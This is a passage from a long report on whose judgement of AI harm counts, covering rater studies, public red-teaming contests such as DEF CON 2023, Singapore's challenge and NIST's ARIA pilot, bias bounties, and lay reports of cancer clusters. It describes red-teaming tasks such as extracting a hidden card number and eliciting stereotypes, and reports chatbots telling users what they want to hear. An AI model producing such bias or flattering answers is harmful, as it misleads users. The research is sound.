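### Disabled people's ratings of ableist comments

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) came closer in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* by including controls. They collected 175 social media comments they classed as ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 they did not. 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people each rated up to ten comments on a ten-point scale, and four language models rated all 200.

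| Average ableism rating | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Disabled people gave the ableist comments higher ratings than non-disabled people did, but the two groups rated the other comments about the same. This suggests that disabled people were more sensitive to ableism, and not just inclined to rate everything highly. GPT-4's ratings showed a slightly larger gap between the two kinds of comment than the disabled raters' did, so telling them apart did not require experience of disability.

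The controls were fairly easy, however. Some had nothing to do with disability, and others were disabled people's accounts of their own lives. A clumsy but harmless question about a wheelchair would be a harder control. The researchers had also found many of the ableist comments by searching, often in disability forums, for posts in which people called something ableist or offensive. The affected group had therefore helped define the standard that its members then met.

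One comment explained that a certain word is a slur and harms people with dwarfism. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, but Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A moderation system that made this mistake could remove posts by people defending themselves. Three commercial toxicity classifiers instead underrated the ableist comments, giving them average toxicity scores between 3.3 and 4.0, compared with 7.1 from disabled people.

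### When outsiders report more harm

Members of a targeted group sometimes report less toxicity than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings from people who belong to the group that a piece of content targets (in-group raters) with ratings from people who do not (out-group raters). Out-group raters rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than in-group raters did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic.

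The study uses "missed harm" for cases where outsiders overlook something members consider harmful, and "amplified harm" for cases where outsiders object to something members consider benign. The two were more evenly balanced for content about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. One possible explanation is that Americans have become especially alert to prejudice against some groups and overestimate what will offend those groups.

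This conflicts with a simple reading of STAR, where members reported more hate speech overall. But the tasks differed, since STAR's annotators judged whether a chatbot had broken a rule. STAR's overall figure also combines several groups, and outsiders may have been stricter for some of them. If a developer recruits members only to catch missed harm, those members may also remove some of the outsiders' false alarms.

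The terms "missed" and "amplified" imply that the members' judgement is correct. That is reasonable when a woman reports that a comment insulted her, but her reaction can't show whether it would insult most women. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people rating AI-generated images, points out that raters can be more certain about harm to themselves than about harm to unnamed others. Black raters also gave the two kinds of harm much closer scores than white raters did.

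### Trained policy raters and AI-generated images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people in Britain and the United States directly about harm. The participants were spread evenly across 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. They rated 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Every image in the resulting dataset, DIVE, has ratings from 20 to 30 of these groups.

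The images came from a public contest to find unsafe output. Five professionals trained in safety policy had already rated each one, and the researchers ran two automated classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, on the images. The policy raters' majority and both classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 images chosen to represent bias (68%), compared with 38% of the sexually explicit ones and 35% of the violent ones. Rastogi and colleagues found that the policy raters and both classifiers missed many cases of bias when judged against the diverse raters' most common score.

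The selection of images exaggerates how much the policy raters miss. The researchers deliberately favoured images that had caused disagreement, and in 366 of the 1,000, all five policy raters had disagreed with the contestant who submitted the image as unsafe. Images that the contestant and all five policy raters considered unsafe made up 44% of the original collection but under 6% of the sample. The study also compared only five policy raters with a much larger panel, and more policy raters might have caught some of the cases the panel caught.

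The researchers did not know the policy raters' gender, age or ethnicity, so they could not separate the effect of training from the effect of background. They also did not match raters to the people in the images. A South Asian rater might rate a biased picture of Mexican men, so the study tests the value of a varied panel more than the value of a panel of affected people.

Differences between demographic groups were real but modest. When a random Black rater and a random white rater each scored harm to themselves, the Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving the higher score, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For harm to others, the probability was 0.53. In simulations with panels of five, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias images that panels of everybody else would probably pass. That is about 6% of the images, which could matter to a company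 that produces millions of them. But overall agreement among raters was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a rater's group only weakly predicted their answer.

### Models as stand-ins for affected raters

A cheaper option is to ask a language model to answer as a member of the group would. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma. Without a demographic identity to adopt, its scores barely correlated with people's ratings (0.02). Giving it one raised the correlation to 0.23. Adding examples of human ratings did not help. A larger model might do better.

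In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) found that disabled people judged a model's annotations of ableist language more favourably than those written by other disabled people. They asked 110 people with various disabilities to mark ableist language in short stories about characters with the same disabilities, explain the problem and suggest a correction. They combined these comments into one set of annotations per story and had GPT-4o produce another. Just over 100 other disabled people then judged both sets, believing both came from AI.

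Participants agreed with GPT-4o's annotations about 72% of the time, and with the community's about as often. When asked to choose, 44% preferred GPT-4o's, 23% preferred the community's, and the rest had no preference. The community's annotations scored slightly higher at identifying ableist phrases in six of the seven stories, while GPT-4o's corrections scored higher in six. Some reviewers may therefore be better at finding faults and others at correcting them.

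Much of the preference for GPT-4o came from its style. Participants liked its clear, consistent format, and the researchers had told the human annotators to write like a spell checker and leave out personal stories. GPT-4o had also drafted the summaries of the human comments, and the researchers then edited those drafts by hand. By contrast, the disabled people in Phutane's study found models' explanations generic and condescending, but they were judging explanations of hostile comments rather than corrections to stories.

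Smith's study also shows how much members of one group can disagree, with agreement beyond chance ranging from 0.18 to 0.40 within the seven disability categories. About a third of participants objected to a line in which a blind character feels "a sense of accomplishment" as her coffee brews. Another participant wrote, "I didn't think this story was ableist at all", but began to agree after reading the AI's notes. This person may have learned to recognise a harm from the notes or may simply have been swayed by their suggestion of one.

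Models often agree with one another more than people do, which can make their ratings look more reliable than they are, since the models may share the same false assumptions. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 language models rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotypes, and their ratings of a typical item varied less than human raters' did. But *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found only moderate agreement between several automated safety judges, with scores of 0.47 and 0.48 for some pairs. One safety judge agreed more closely with a measure of factual accuracy, at 0.67, so it may partly have been detecting wrong answers instead of harmful ones.

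### Clinicians and mental health chatbots

Tests of mental health chatbots usually use clinicians' judgments as the reference. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 licensed clinicians and a language model rated simulated conversations in which a chatbot had to respond to possible suicide risk. The language model gave the top rating, "Best Practice", in 88% of its ratings, compared with 46% for the clinicians. Clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour as actively damaging 7% of the time, and the language model never did.

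The clinicians often disagreed with one another too. Their ratings matched 48% of the time on whether the chatbot had detected the risk and 36% on whether it had acted appropriately. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two specialists and a model judged whether counselling conversations were harmful. The model agreed with the specialists in 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

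People who have used mental health services might notice faults that clinicians miss, such as a reassuring phrase that makes someone stop talking. There is little evidence either way. In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), people who had received treatment rated a depression-screening chatbot's recommendations slightly lower than others did. The two groups' other three ratings did not differ, and one difference among many comparisons could be due to chance. The ratings also measured satisfaction, not whether the recommendations were wrong.

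The simulated conversations rest on the assumption that the simulated users talk like real people at risk, which people who have been at risk themselves could help to check. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians' ratings of a simulated user's risk matched the intended level 72% of the time. When they differed, clinicians nearly always saw less risk than intended. They typically rated the way the simulated users communicated as only "somewhat realistic". Clinicians know how patients talk to them, but people who have written to a chatbot while at risk may know better what people write when no professional is present.

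## Records of public red-teaming and user audits of AI systems

In the experiments on raters, researchers chose the outputs that people judged. People who use a product find its faults on their own, and in recent years companies, hacker conventions and governments have also invited the public to try to make AI systems fail. These exercises leave records of what people reported, how the reports were checked and sometimes what the developer changed. Almost none had a comparison group doing the same task, so they are weak evidence on whether lay people found more than specialists would have.

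### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018 Twitter began using an algorithm to crop photo previews around whatever it predicted people would look at first. In September 2020 users noticed that when a tall picture had a white person at one end and a Black person at the other, the preview often showed the white person. Many users tested this by posting more pictures. Customers who suspected the Apple Card of giving women lower credit limits couldn't run a similar test, because they had no way to rerun the decision.

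By its own account, Twitter had tested the algorithm for racial and gender bias before releasing the feature and found none. Its engineers had put two faces from different groups into one image, recorded which one the algorithm favoured, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. After the complaints, the company tested again. In May 2021 it reported that the algorithm departed from an equal chance by 4% in favour of white people over Black people and by 8% in favour of women over men. The difference was 7% in favour of white women over Black women and 2% in favour of white men over Black men.

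The first test may have found nothing because it was too small. If a 4% departure from parity means that the algorithm picks the white face 54 times in 100, a test with 200 pairs has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. An 80% chance would require about 1,200 pairs. The users had even weaker evidence, because an unbiased algorithm would also pick the white face in half of their pictures, and the most striking examples spread furthest. They were right that the algorithm was biased, but the bias was smaller than their pictures suggested.

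Another complaint, that the algorithm cropped photographs of women to show their bodies, appears to have been mistaken. Twitter found that about three in every 100 crops were centred away from the head, for men and women alike, usually on something like the number on a sports shirt.

Earlier that May, Twitter had started showing ordinary photographs in full on phones, and it concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. A fairer algorithm would have passed the test of equal chances but still decided for users whom to leave out.

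That August the company offered prizes for finding other biases in the same algorithm. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest as the company's first "algorithmic bias bounty". The winner, a graduate student in computer science, showed that the algorithm favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white hair and people in wheelchairs. Later bounties have also mostly rewarded technical people. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) lists winners from AI engineering, data science, mathematics, quantum computing and other fields. Opening a contest to everyone does not ensure that the people affected by the bias will enter or win.

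### DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosted a public contest to make chatbots fail, using models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations on 21 set tasks, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Participants submitted 6,384 of these conversations as successes, and the organisers accepted 2,702, which is 42% of the submissions (the slides give 45.39%) and 15% of all the conversations.

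The table combines the number of conversations in the slides with success rates from ITPro Today, which covered the organisers' later report.

| Kind of failure | Conversations | Success rate of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented places | 1,069 | 61% |
| False statements about the law | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrecting for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Calling one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
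| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The 76% covers only conversations in which participants had tried to cause errors and thought they had succeeded, so it is not the rate at which chatbots ordinarily get sums wrong. The ranking of failures is more useful. The chatbots of 2023 seldom endorsed atrocities, but they readily got facts wrong, and they often accepted a false claim in a question and elaborated on it. Users need no hacking skill to cause that last failure. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints a summary in which the organisers warn that innocent users can steer a chatbot towards the answer they want to hear just by chatting about their preferences and circumstances.

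On some tasks, the way the organisers confirmed errors limited what participants could find. For false statements about the law, citizens' rights or the economy, a participant had to be able to show the error using Wikipedia. This was a sensible way to check many claims in a weekend, but it excluded the kind of error that lay people are most likely to catch and experts to miss. A benefit claimant, for example, might have known that a chatbot had described the official appeals process and not the one her local office follows, but she could not have shown this using Wikipedia.

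Michigan Public (2023) reported just after the event that the companies said they would use the data to make their systems safer. The organisers' summary mentions no resulting changes, and outsiders would struggle to trace any because the published conversations do not identify the vendor. Some vendors supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with extra layers of protection, so an average over all eight does not describe any single product that people used.

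### Singapore and the ARIA pilot

On 5 November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had experts in culture, language and AI from nine Asian countries test four language models for prejudice about social groups in their own countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, they elicited it more than 1,000 times, in English and regional languages. In December, more than 300 people from seven of the countries tried to do the same online. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) puts the total number of participants at over 350, which implies that roughly 50 experts took part in person.

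The two phases are a weak comparison of specialists with the public because one lasted a single event and the other 12 days, and they covered different sets of countries. Some of the experts must also have belonged to the groups whose stereotypes they were testing, so a higher success rate among them could have come from their expertise or from their membership in those groups. The results appeared on 11 February 2025, and Magzter carried a news report that the models had given offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a contest for testing image generators that has likewise recruited in Sub-Saharan Africa to find rare problems that standard tests may overlook.

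The American exercise was part of Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its organisers, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), describe it in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 enrolled. Participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, errors and nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser, and plot spoilers from a film and television guide. Kennedy and colleagues do not report how many failures they found.

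The organisers then chose the team for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. This method selects people who are good at provoking failures, but they may not be the people who recognise the important ones. Someone with kidney disease who spotted a single dangerous meal plan could easily have scored too low for an invitation.

### What contests cover and what users meet

Weidinger and colleagues, who compared members of targeted groups with outsiders in the STAR experiment, also mapped what red-teamers talk about. They took dialogues from STAR, DEF CON 2023 and an earlier exercise by Anthropic, along with dialogues that users of a proprietary system had flagged because it behaved badly. Software grouped the dialogues by similar content into 20 clusters, which reviewers then named.

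| Topic | Flagged by users | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Software and image analysis | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and questions about AI training | 11.0% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Maths | 2.2% | 9.2% | below 0.1% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 0.8% | 12.7% | 0.2% |

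Advice and recommendations accounted for 954 of the 3,165 dialogues that users flagged, but only 16 of the 3,883 from DEF CON. A developer who treated the DEF CON contest as a sample of everyday failures would have seen almost none of the largest category of user-flagged dialogues. The ARIA pilot, which included meal plans and itineraries, came closer to covering this category.

However, the other exercises were no better. One way to measure how well two sets of dialogues match is to add up the smaller of their two shares in each cluster, so that identical mixes score 100%. Across all 20 clusters, DEF CON's match with the users' flags is 45%, STAR's is 31% and Anthropic's is 30%. The public contest was therefore somewhat closer to users' complaints than the two company exercises, although 11 of its 45 points come from the cluster of refusals.

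The map has some weaknesses. Weidinger and colleagues warn that the models' different writing styles may have influenced where dialogues were placed on it, and the users could upload documents while STAR's red-teamers could not. Users also flag only what they notice, so a tenant who believes a wrong answer about her rights will not flag it. It may also be reasonable to spend more of a contest on leaked card numbers than on poor restaurant tips, because a rare failure can do more damage.

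### How instructions steer the search

DEF CON's organisers set 21 tasks, and the clusters of conversations largely follow them. Weidinger and colleagues nevertheless describe the event's instructions as more open-ended than those in their own study, STAR, and conclude that open instructions did not produce broader coverage. At DEF CON, finding a hidden credit card number drew 2,350 conversations, more than any other task, while false information about citizens' rights drew 275. Points and three prizes, each a $4,500 graphics processor, gave people a reason to choose the tasks that seemed easiest. STAR's red-teamers were told to attack rules about hate speech and stereotypes, and most of their dialogues were about gender and race.

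In Deng and colleagues' study, 45 students looked for harms in images from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and could consult examples from earlier expert audits. Students who viewed more examples reported more harms per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but those who viewed many often submitted direct variations on those examples. Race or gender made up 69% of the 205 labels students used for affected groups. Nobody combined disability with education, or age with income.

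Beginners may find nothing without examples. Even with examples, the students took over 12 minutes on average to file a first report. One AI developer told Deng and colleagues that good audits should be "independent from what developers already know", which is hard to achieve if developers write the introduction. One possible compromise is to let people search alone before showing them examples, and to keep the two sets of findings separate. Twelve of the 45 students said that seeing which topics others had covered most pushed them towards neglected ones, so a list of what is already known may narrow the search less than examples do.

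### Graduates of stigmatised universities

South Koreans use the word *jibangdae*, often as an insult, for universities outside the Seoul area. Graduates of these universities can face prejudice from employers, colleagues and prospective partners. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates who had felt this stigma and gave each 45 minutes to make a chatbot express it.

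The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 failed and 14 ambiguous. The ambiguous attempts often involved an answer that was part harmful and part safe, or a participant who had asked for the prejudice too directly. Most participants struggled until their first success and then improved quickly.

Participants based their attempts on everyday experience. One, a private tutor, used what older students had told him about the parents in a competitive neighbourhood, and others used job interviews and blind dates. Participants also followed up answers that made them uneasy in the same way a real encounter had.

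The most common harmful behaviour, which they noted 35 times, was assuming that these graduates were inferior. In 27 cases the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Some of these answers advised the graduate to overcome it by personal effort, which participants consistently judged harmful. One participant also objected to the safe answers because they always rejected discrimination in the same way, even though the chatbot's discrimination took many forms. Those answers would satisfy a policy that requires only a refusal, so this may be a gap in the specification.

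The participant who objected to the safe answers also said that people who had not experienced the stereotype could not ask the deeper questions. The study included no outsiders, so it could not test this claim. STAR included both group members and outsiders, and found no clear difference in how often they provoked a breach.

Experience did not always make people more willing to report a harm. When a chatbot backed up a prejudice with statistics, many participants set aside their discomfort and made themselves rate the answer as safe. Some began to suspect that the chatbot's answers reflected what everyone privately thought. Affected people may therefore recognise a harm but talk themselves out of reporting it, especially if they think the model is more objective than they are.

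The work also raised participants' distress by 1.1 times the standard deviation of the changes, and their negative feelings by about the same amount. Participants became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group, although their self-esteem did not measurably change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, despite having screened out applicants with signs of trauma and provided breaks and monitoring. Without a control group, it is unclear how much of this came from reading insults about oneself and how much from 45 minutes of demanding work with offensive material. Most participants said they would do it again, and several were proud of having helped to protect others.

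### Checking what the crowd reports

The students in the WeAudit study filed 164 reports, 74% of which relied on comparing pictures from different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images of Pakistani people until comparing them with images of Indian people, which were much better in quality. The comparison may have mattered as much as the student's background, since an outsider shown both sets could have noticed the difference.

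To check the reports, Deng and colleagues recruited 84 online workers. On average, 80% of the workers who read a report understood why its writer found the images harmful. This tests whether the report is clear, not whether the model regularly makes such images. In a few cases the researchers understood the harm but most of the workers did not, and Deng and colleagues suspect that the writers belonged to groups that were rare among the workers. A majority vote would have discarded these reports, even though user audits are meant to collect them.

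Deng and colleagues conclude that the students found previously undetected harms, but no expert group audited the same model with the same tools. The students also came from a single American university. The researchers chose students to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early prototype.

Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, went further in checking what people had found. In autumn 2023 they held a contest at Pennsylvania State University in which students and staff tried to elicit biased output from AI tools. According to the preprint, *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (2024), 52 people submitted 75 entries. The researchers set aside nine, mainly for poor quality, and ran the other 66 repeatedly on nine language models. They reproduced a bias for 53, or 80%, and sorted these into eight types.

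An entry needed to pass on only one of the nine models, which is a low bar. About half of the entries asked a model to choose between two options, and these passed if the model chose the same option in at least 15 of 20 runs. A model choosing at random would do this 4% of the time, so an entry tested on nine such models would have a 32% chance of passing by luck. A lopsided preference also may not be a bias. For example, one participant complained that a chatbot favored an AI over an undergraduate for a data analysis job.

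For the remaining entries, the models wrote freely, and an entry counted as a bias if an automated check found even one biased answer. If the check wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100, it would have an 84% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 180 harmless answers, 20 from each model. Some of the 53 biases are surely real, but a stricter test, such as comparing each entry with a harmless control, would show how many.

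Participants also posted their entries where everyone could see them, and community votes helped decide the winners. This may have inspired people, but it means similar entries are not independent discoveries. Neither this contest nor the WeAudit study had a comparison group.

### Why findings stall

A developer can dismiss a single bad output as a fluke, because no model is right every time. Twitter's users had faced this problem, and so did the organisers of DEF CON's contest. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* told participants in the 2024 contest to submit a representative set of examples that demonstrated a tendency. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the new format as less flashy and more procedural.

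The rule makes findings harder to ignore but also harder to produce. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 2% of conversations about a certain illness, a patient who tests it in 200 such conversations will see about four dangerous answers. She can then conclude only that the rate is probably between 0.5% and 5%. Few patients have the time or software to run this many tests, even if they were the first to see the problem.

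In 2024, 495 hackers examined OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from its safety programme ruled on each report, according to *To Err is AI* (2024), and paid participants who showed that the public needed more information about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. The organisers also arranged for independent experts to help settle disputes. This gave participants a way to get a decision on each finding, which the 2023 contest had not clearly provided. But the panel decided on changes to the model's documentation. A warning that a model is unreliable in Hindi would correct a false description without improving the model for Hindi speakers.

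Reports can also get lost inside a company. The developers whom Deng and colleagues interviewed welcomed the students' reports, and several could imagine using the system. But they said that they have no list of right answers to check reports against, that free-text comments are slow to analyse in bulk, and that an unusual complaint could be noise or the one important signal from a minority. The developers were describing only what they thought they would do with the reports, and the study itself led to no change in Stable Diffusion.

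Sometimes nobody who receives the report feels responsible for the fault. Kennedy and colleagues point out that companies that build products on somebody else's model may trust that it is safe enough. Twitter had no such excuse, since it owned both the algorithm and the product and faced the embarrassment itself. It could also remove the feature without much harm to its business, which a company whose whole product is a chatbot can't do.

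Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that the public could only evaluate systems that companies had already built, not influence those still in development. By then, a developer can add a filter or a warning much more easily than it can reconsider the system's purpose. One practitioner told them, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users", meaning people who do not intend to attack anything.

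### Simulated users and shared work

Recruiting affected people is slow, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that taking part can hurt them, so developers have good reason to hand some of the work to software. Guo and colleagues divided the work sensibly by having people propose the biases and computers repeat the tests. Running 66 entries 20 times on nine models takes 11,880 runs, far more than 52 people could have managed by hand. With such help, a patient who had seen one dangerous answer could meet the 2024 contest's requirement for a representative set without learning to program.

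Weidinger and colleagues suggest another division of labor, in which automated tools work through combinations of topics and target groups, and people decide which risks matter and judge the difficult cases. Affected people would still set the requirement and would have fewer outputs to read, although the difficult cases may be the most upsetting.

A simulated persona, a language model playing a member of a group, would have to find the fault unprompted. When Rastogi and colleagues gave a small model demographic identities, its ratings still matched people's only weakly. Rating is easier than finding a fault, because somebody else has already chosen what to look at. A persona can draw on whatever people have written about regional universities, but the tutor in Kim's study heard his story in conversation with older students. If the persona and the chatbot were trained on much the same text,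 they may also share the same gaps, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

Personas might still find real faults. The equal-numbers comparison could test this, with personas in place of the second panel and a check on every report from both sides. If the personas' confirmed findings included nearly everything that affected participants found, the case for recruiting people would rest on their right to a say rather than on what they know. Personas may be useful even if they fail that test. Once a graduate has found one way in which a chatbot belittles her, software can search for a hundred more without her having to read them all.

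## What happened when lay alarms were investigated

Health departments that investigate suspected disease clusters keep records of the alarms that were not confirmed, which histories of lay expertise mostly leave out. Tracking each alarm to its outcome gives an idea of how often lay reports are right. It also lets investigators check what people noticed separately from what they think caused it, although people usually report the two together.

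### Two decades of suspected cancer clusters

A cancer cluster is a higher number of cancer cases than expected among a group of people in one area over a set period. Americans who suspect one usually contact their state health department, which can compare local cases with the rate elsewhere. For *Cancer clusters in the USA* (2012), Goodman, Naiman and colleagues collected every public report they could find of state or federal investigations between 1990 and 2011 prompted by people who thought their community had too much cancer. They found 428 investigations in 38 states, covering 567 cancer concerns, about half of which were about cancer in general.

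Investigators confirmed an excess for 72 of the 567, or 13%. They linked three of these to an environmental exposure and found a clear cause for only one, a cluster of cancers of the lining of the lungs around Charleston, South Carolina. Twelve of the 19 people in that cluster had worked at the naval shipyard, and doctors already knew that asbestos in shipyards caused this cancer. The other two excesses linked to an exposure were childhood cancer clusters in Toms River, New Jersey, and Woburn, Massachusetts, where the evidence was much less certain.

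The 13% covers only the 567 concerns that had passed a first screening, so it is not the share of all alarms that are right. Most inquiries end with a phone call, for instance when an official explains that the cases are different common cancers. Some of the 72 confirmed excesses are also probably due to chance. If people had picked places to worry about at random, a test that wrongly flags one ordinary place in 20 would have confirmed about 28 of the 567.

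Doctors have learned more from clusters among people who share a job or a medicine than from clusters among neighbours. Goodman and colleagues cite asbestos workers and young women with a rare vaginal cancer whose mothers had taken the drug diethylstilbestrol while pregnant. In both examples, the disease was rare and the exposure heavy, so a few cases stood out. Neighbours more often worry about common cancers and weak exposures, and many people move away before they fall ill.

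### How chance produces a cluster

Suppose 1,000 towns each expect two cases of childhood leukaemia in ten years, and nothing in any of the towns affects the risk. By chance, about 17 towns will have six or more cases, at least three times the expected number. About 135 will have none, which no one will report to the health department. Parents in the 17 towns who blame something local will be wrong, even if they have counted the sick children correctly.

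Drawing the boundary after the cases are known makes the problem worse. If a town has four cases where two would be normal, its rate is twice normal. If three of the four children live in one quarter of the town, where half a case would be normal, the rate there is six times normal. Epidemiologists compare this to a Texan who fires his gun and then draws the target around the bullet hole. Searching through many diseases has a similar effect. Goodman and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 cancers across Minnesota's counties that found 1,500 statistically significant excesses.

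People can also see an excess of cases where there is none, because they do not know how common cancer is. Britt, Beam and colleagues (2026), in *A Standardized Approach to Non-Infectious Disease Cluster Investigations*, describe a US Air Force Reserve unit on a closed, polluted base. In 2023 the unit reported that 18 of its people had developed cancer over ten years. Investigators calculated that a group like this would normally have about 50 cases.

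### Woburn

In 1972, doctors diagnosed leukaemia in Anne Anderson's three-year-old son. She lived in Woburn, a town of about 35,000 people near Boston, and kept meeting other parents whose children had the disease. In *A mother's crusade for clean water* (Harvard School of Public Health, 2013), she recalls reddish, foul-smelling tap water that rotted the pipes. She became convinced that the water was making the children ill, but at first only her mother and her best friend believed her. In 1979, tests found trichloroethylene and other industrial solvents in wells G and H, two of the town's eight, and the state closed them.

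Anderson was right that too many children were ill. *A case-control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (Costas, Knorr and Condon, 2002) reports 21 cases in the 17 years to 1986, when about 5.5 would be expected. Chance alone would produce that many in about four of every ten million such towns, so a search of every town in the country would probably not find a cluster this large that arose by chance. Anderson was also right that something was wrong with the water, although the smell she described was chlorine and only a laboratory could identify the solvents.

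It is harder to establish that the water caused the leukaemia. Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986), in *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn*, found that children with more access to water from the two wells were more likely to develop leukaemia. Anderson and other residents helped plan the study, and volunteers telephoned more than 3,000 households to ask about other illnesses and pregnancies.

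The epidemiologist Brian MacMahon accepted that there was an excess but rejected the well water as the explanation. In *Comment*, a response published with the study, MacMahon (1986) argued that if the water was to blame, a more precise measure of exposure should show a stronger relationship. Instead, dividing the children into exposed and unexposed gave a risk ratio of 3.0, while the more precise measure gave 2.0 for an exposed child with average exposure. Only one of the seven children who fell ill after 1979 had received any water from the wells, and the cluster had shifted to the west of the town, which the wells never supplied.

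He was also concerned that six of the 235 interviewers came from families of children with leukaemia. Leaving out their interviews made almost no difference to the results. But the residents interviewed knew which part of town they lived in, and this may have affected which illnesses they remembered. The leukaemia result was weak because it rested on small numbers. Ross Prentice pointed out in a comment in the same issue that removing one child from the analysis of cumulative exposure raised the p-value from 0.06 to 0.42.

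The state then repeated the work with a better model of where the water had gone. Costas and colleagues compared 19 of the children with 37 similar children who did not have leukaemia. The odds of leukaemia were 8.3 times as high for children whose mothers were exposed during pregnancy, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 95. The odds rose with the amount of contaminated water, a statistically significant trend. Exposure after birth made no difference. If the harm happened before birth, adding up the water a child received over a lifetime was a poor measure of exposure, which may explain MacMahon's puzzle. But the researchers had examined four periods, which made it more likely that one would stand out by chance.

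The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) also reports a statistically significant association between leukaemia and having been breast-fed, although most other research links breastfeeding with a lower risk. Outside reviewers thought the draft's conclusions might be too strong for so few cases. Leukaemia rates in Woburn have been normal since 1986, which is consistent with either the wells or chance having caused the earlier excess. The town did not need to settle this question before closing the wells, because they contained industrial solvents.

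Even a very large excess of cases may never be explained. *Investigating Childhood Leukemia in Churchill County, Nevada* (Rubin, Holmes and colleagues, 2006) describes 16 children with leukaemia in a county where fewer than two cases would be expected. Investigators surveyed 205 people from 69 families and tested blood, urine and cheek cells for 139 chemicals but, according to Goodman and colleagues, found no link to any exposure.

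### A village near a fertiliser plant

In April 2017, residents of Jang-jeom, a South Korean village of about 100 people, petitioned the government to investigate a fertiliser plant 500 metres away. They had counted 19 people with cancer since 2010, and blamed the plant's stench and waste water. In *Cancer cluster among small village residents near the fertilizer plant in Korea*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2021) found fewer cases in the national cancer registry, but the 13 recorded between 2010 and 2016 were still about twice the expected 6.35. The risk relative to nearby areas was higher among people who had lived in the village longer.

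The plant had been illegally drying tobacco leaves to make fertiliser, a process that produces carcinogens called nitrosamines. Investigators found small amounts in dust from five of 15 places in the village and none in dust from five places in two comparison villages. Residents had kept some of the imported leaves, which contained high concentrations of nitrosamines and did not appear in the official waste-tracking system. The residents had identified a likely source, but they could not have known from the smell which chemical to look for.

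Lim and colleagues strongly suspected the plant but did not conclude that it had caused the cancers. They measured the dust more than a year after the plant closed, and the levels were generally too low to explain the illnesses. The environment ministry nevertheless recognised a link, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fertilizer Factory Owner Responsible for Cancer Outbreak*, and the Supreme Court upheld a two-year prison sentence for the plant's owner.

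### Periods after COVID-19 vaccination

In early 2021, many people reported unexpected or heavier menstrual bleeding after a COVID-19 vaccination. The vaccine trials could not show whether they were right. *Investigating trends in those who experience menstrual bleeding changes after SARS-CoV-2 vaccination* (Lee, Junkins and colleagues, 2022) explains that vaccine trials do not usually ask about periods. The specification left out menstrual changes, as arthritis trials had left out fatigue.

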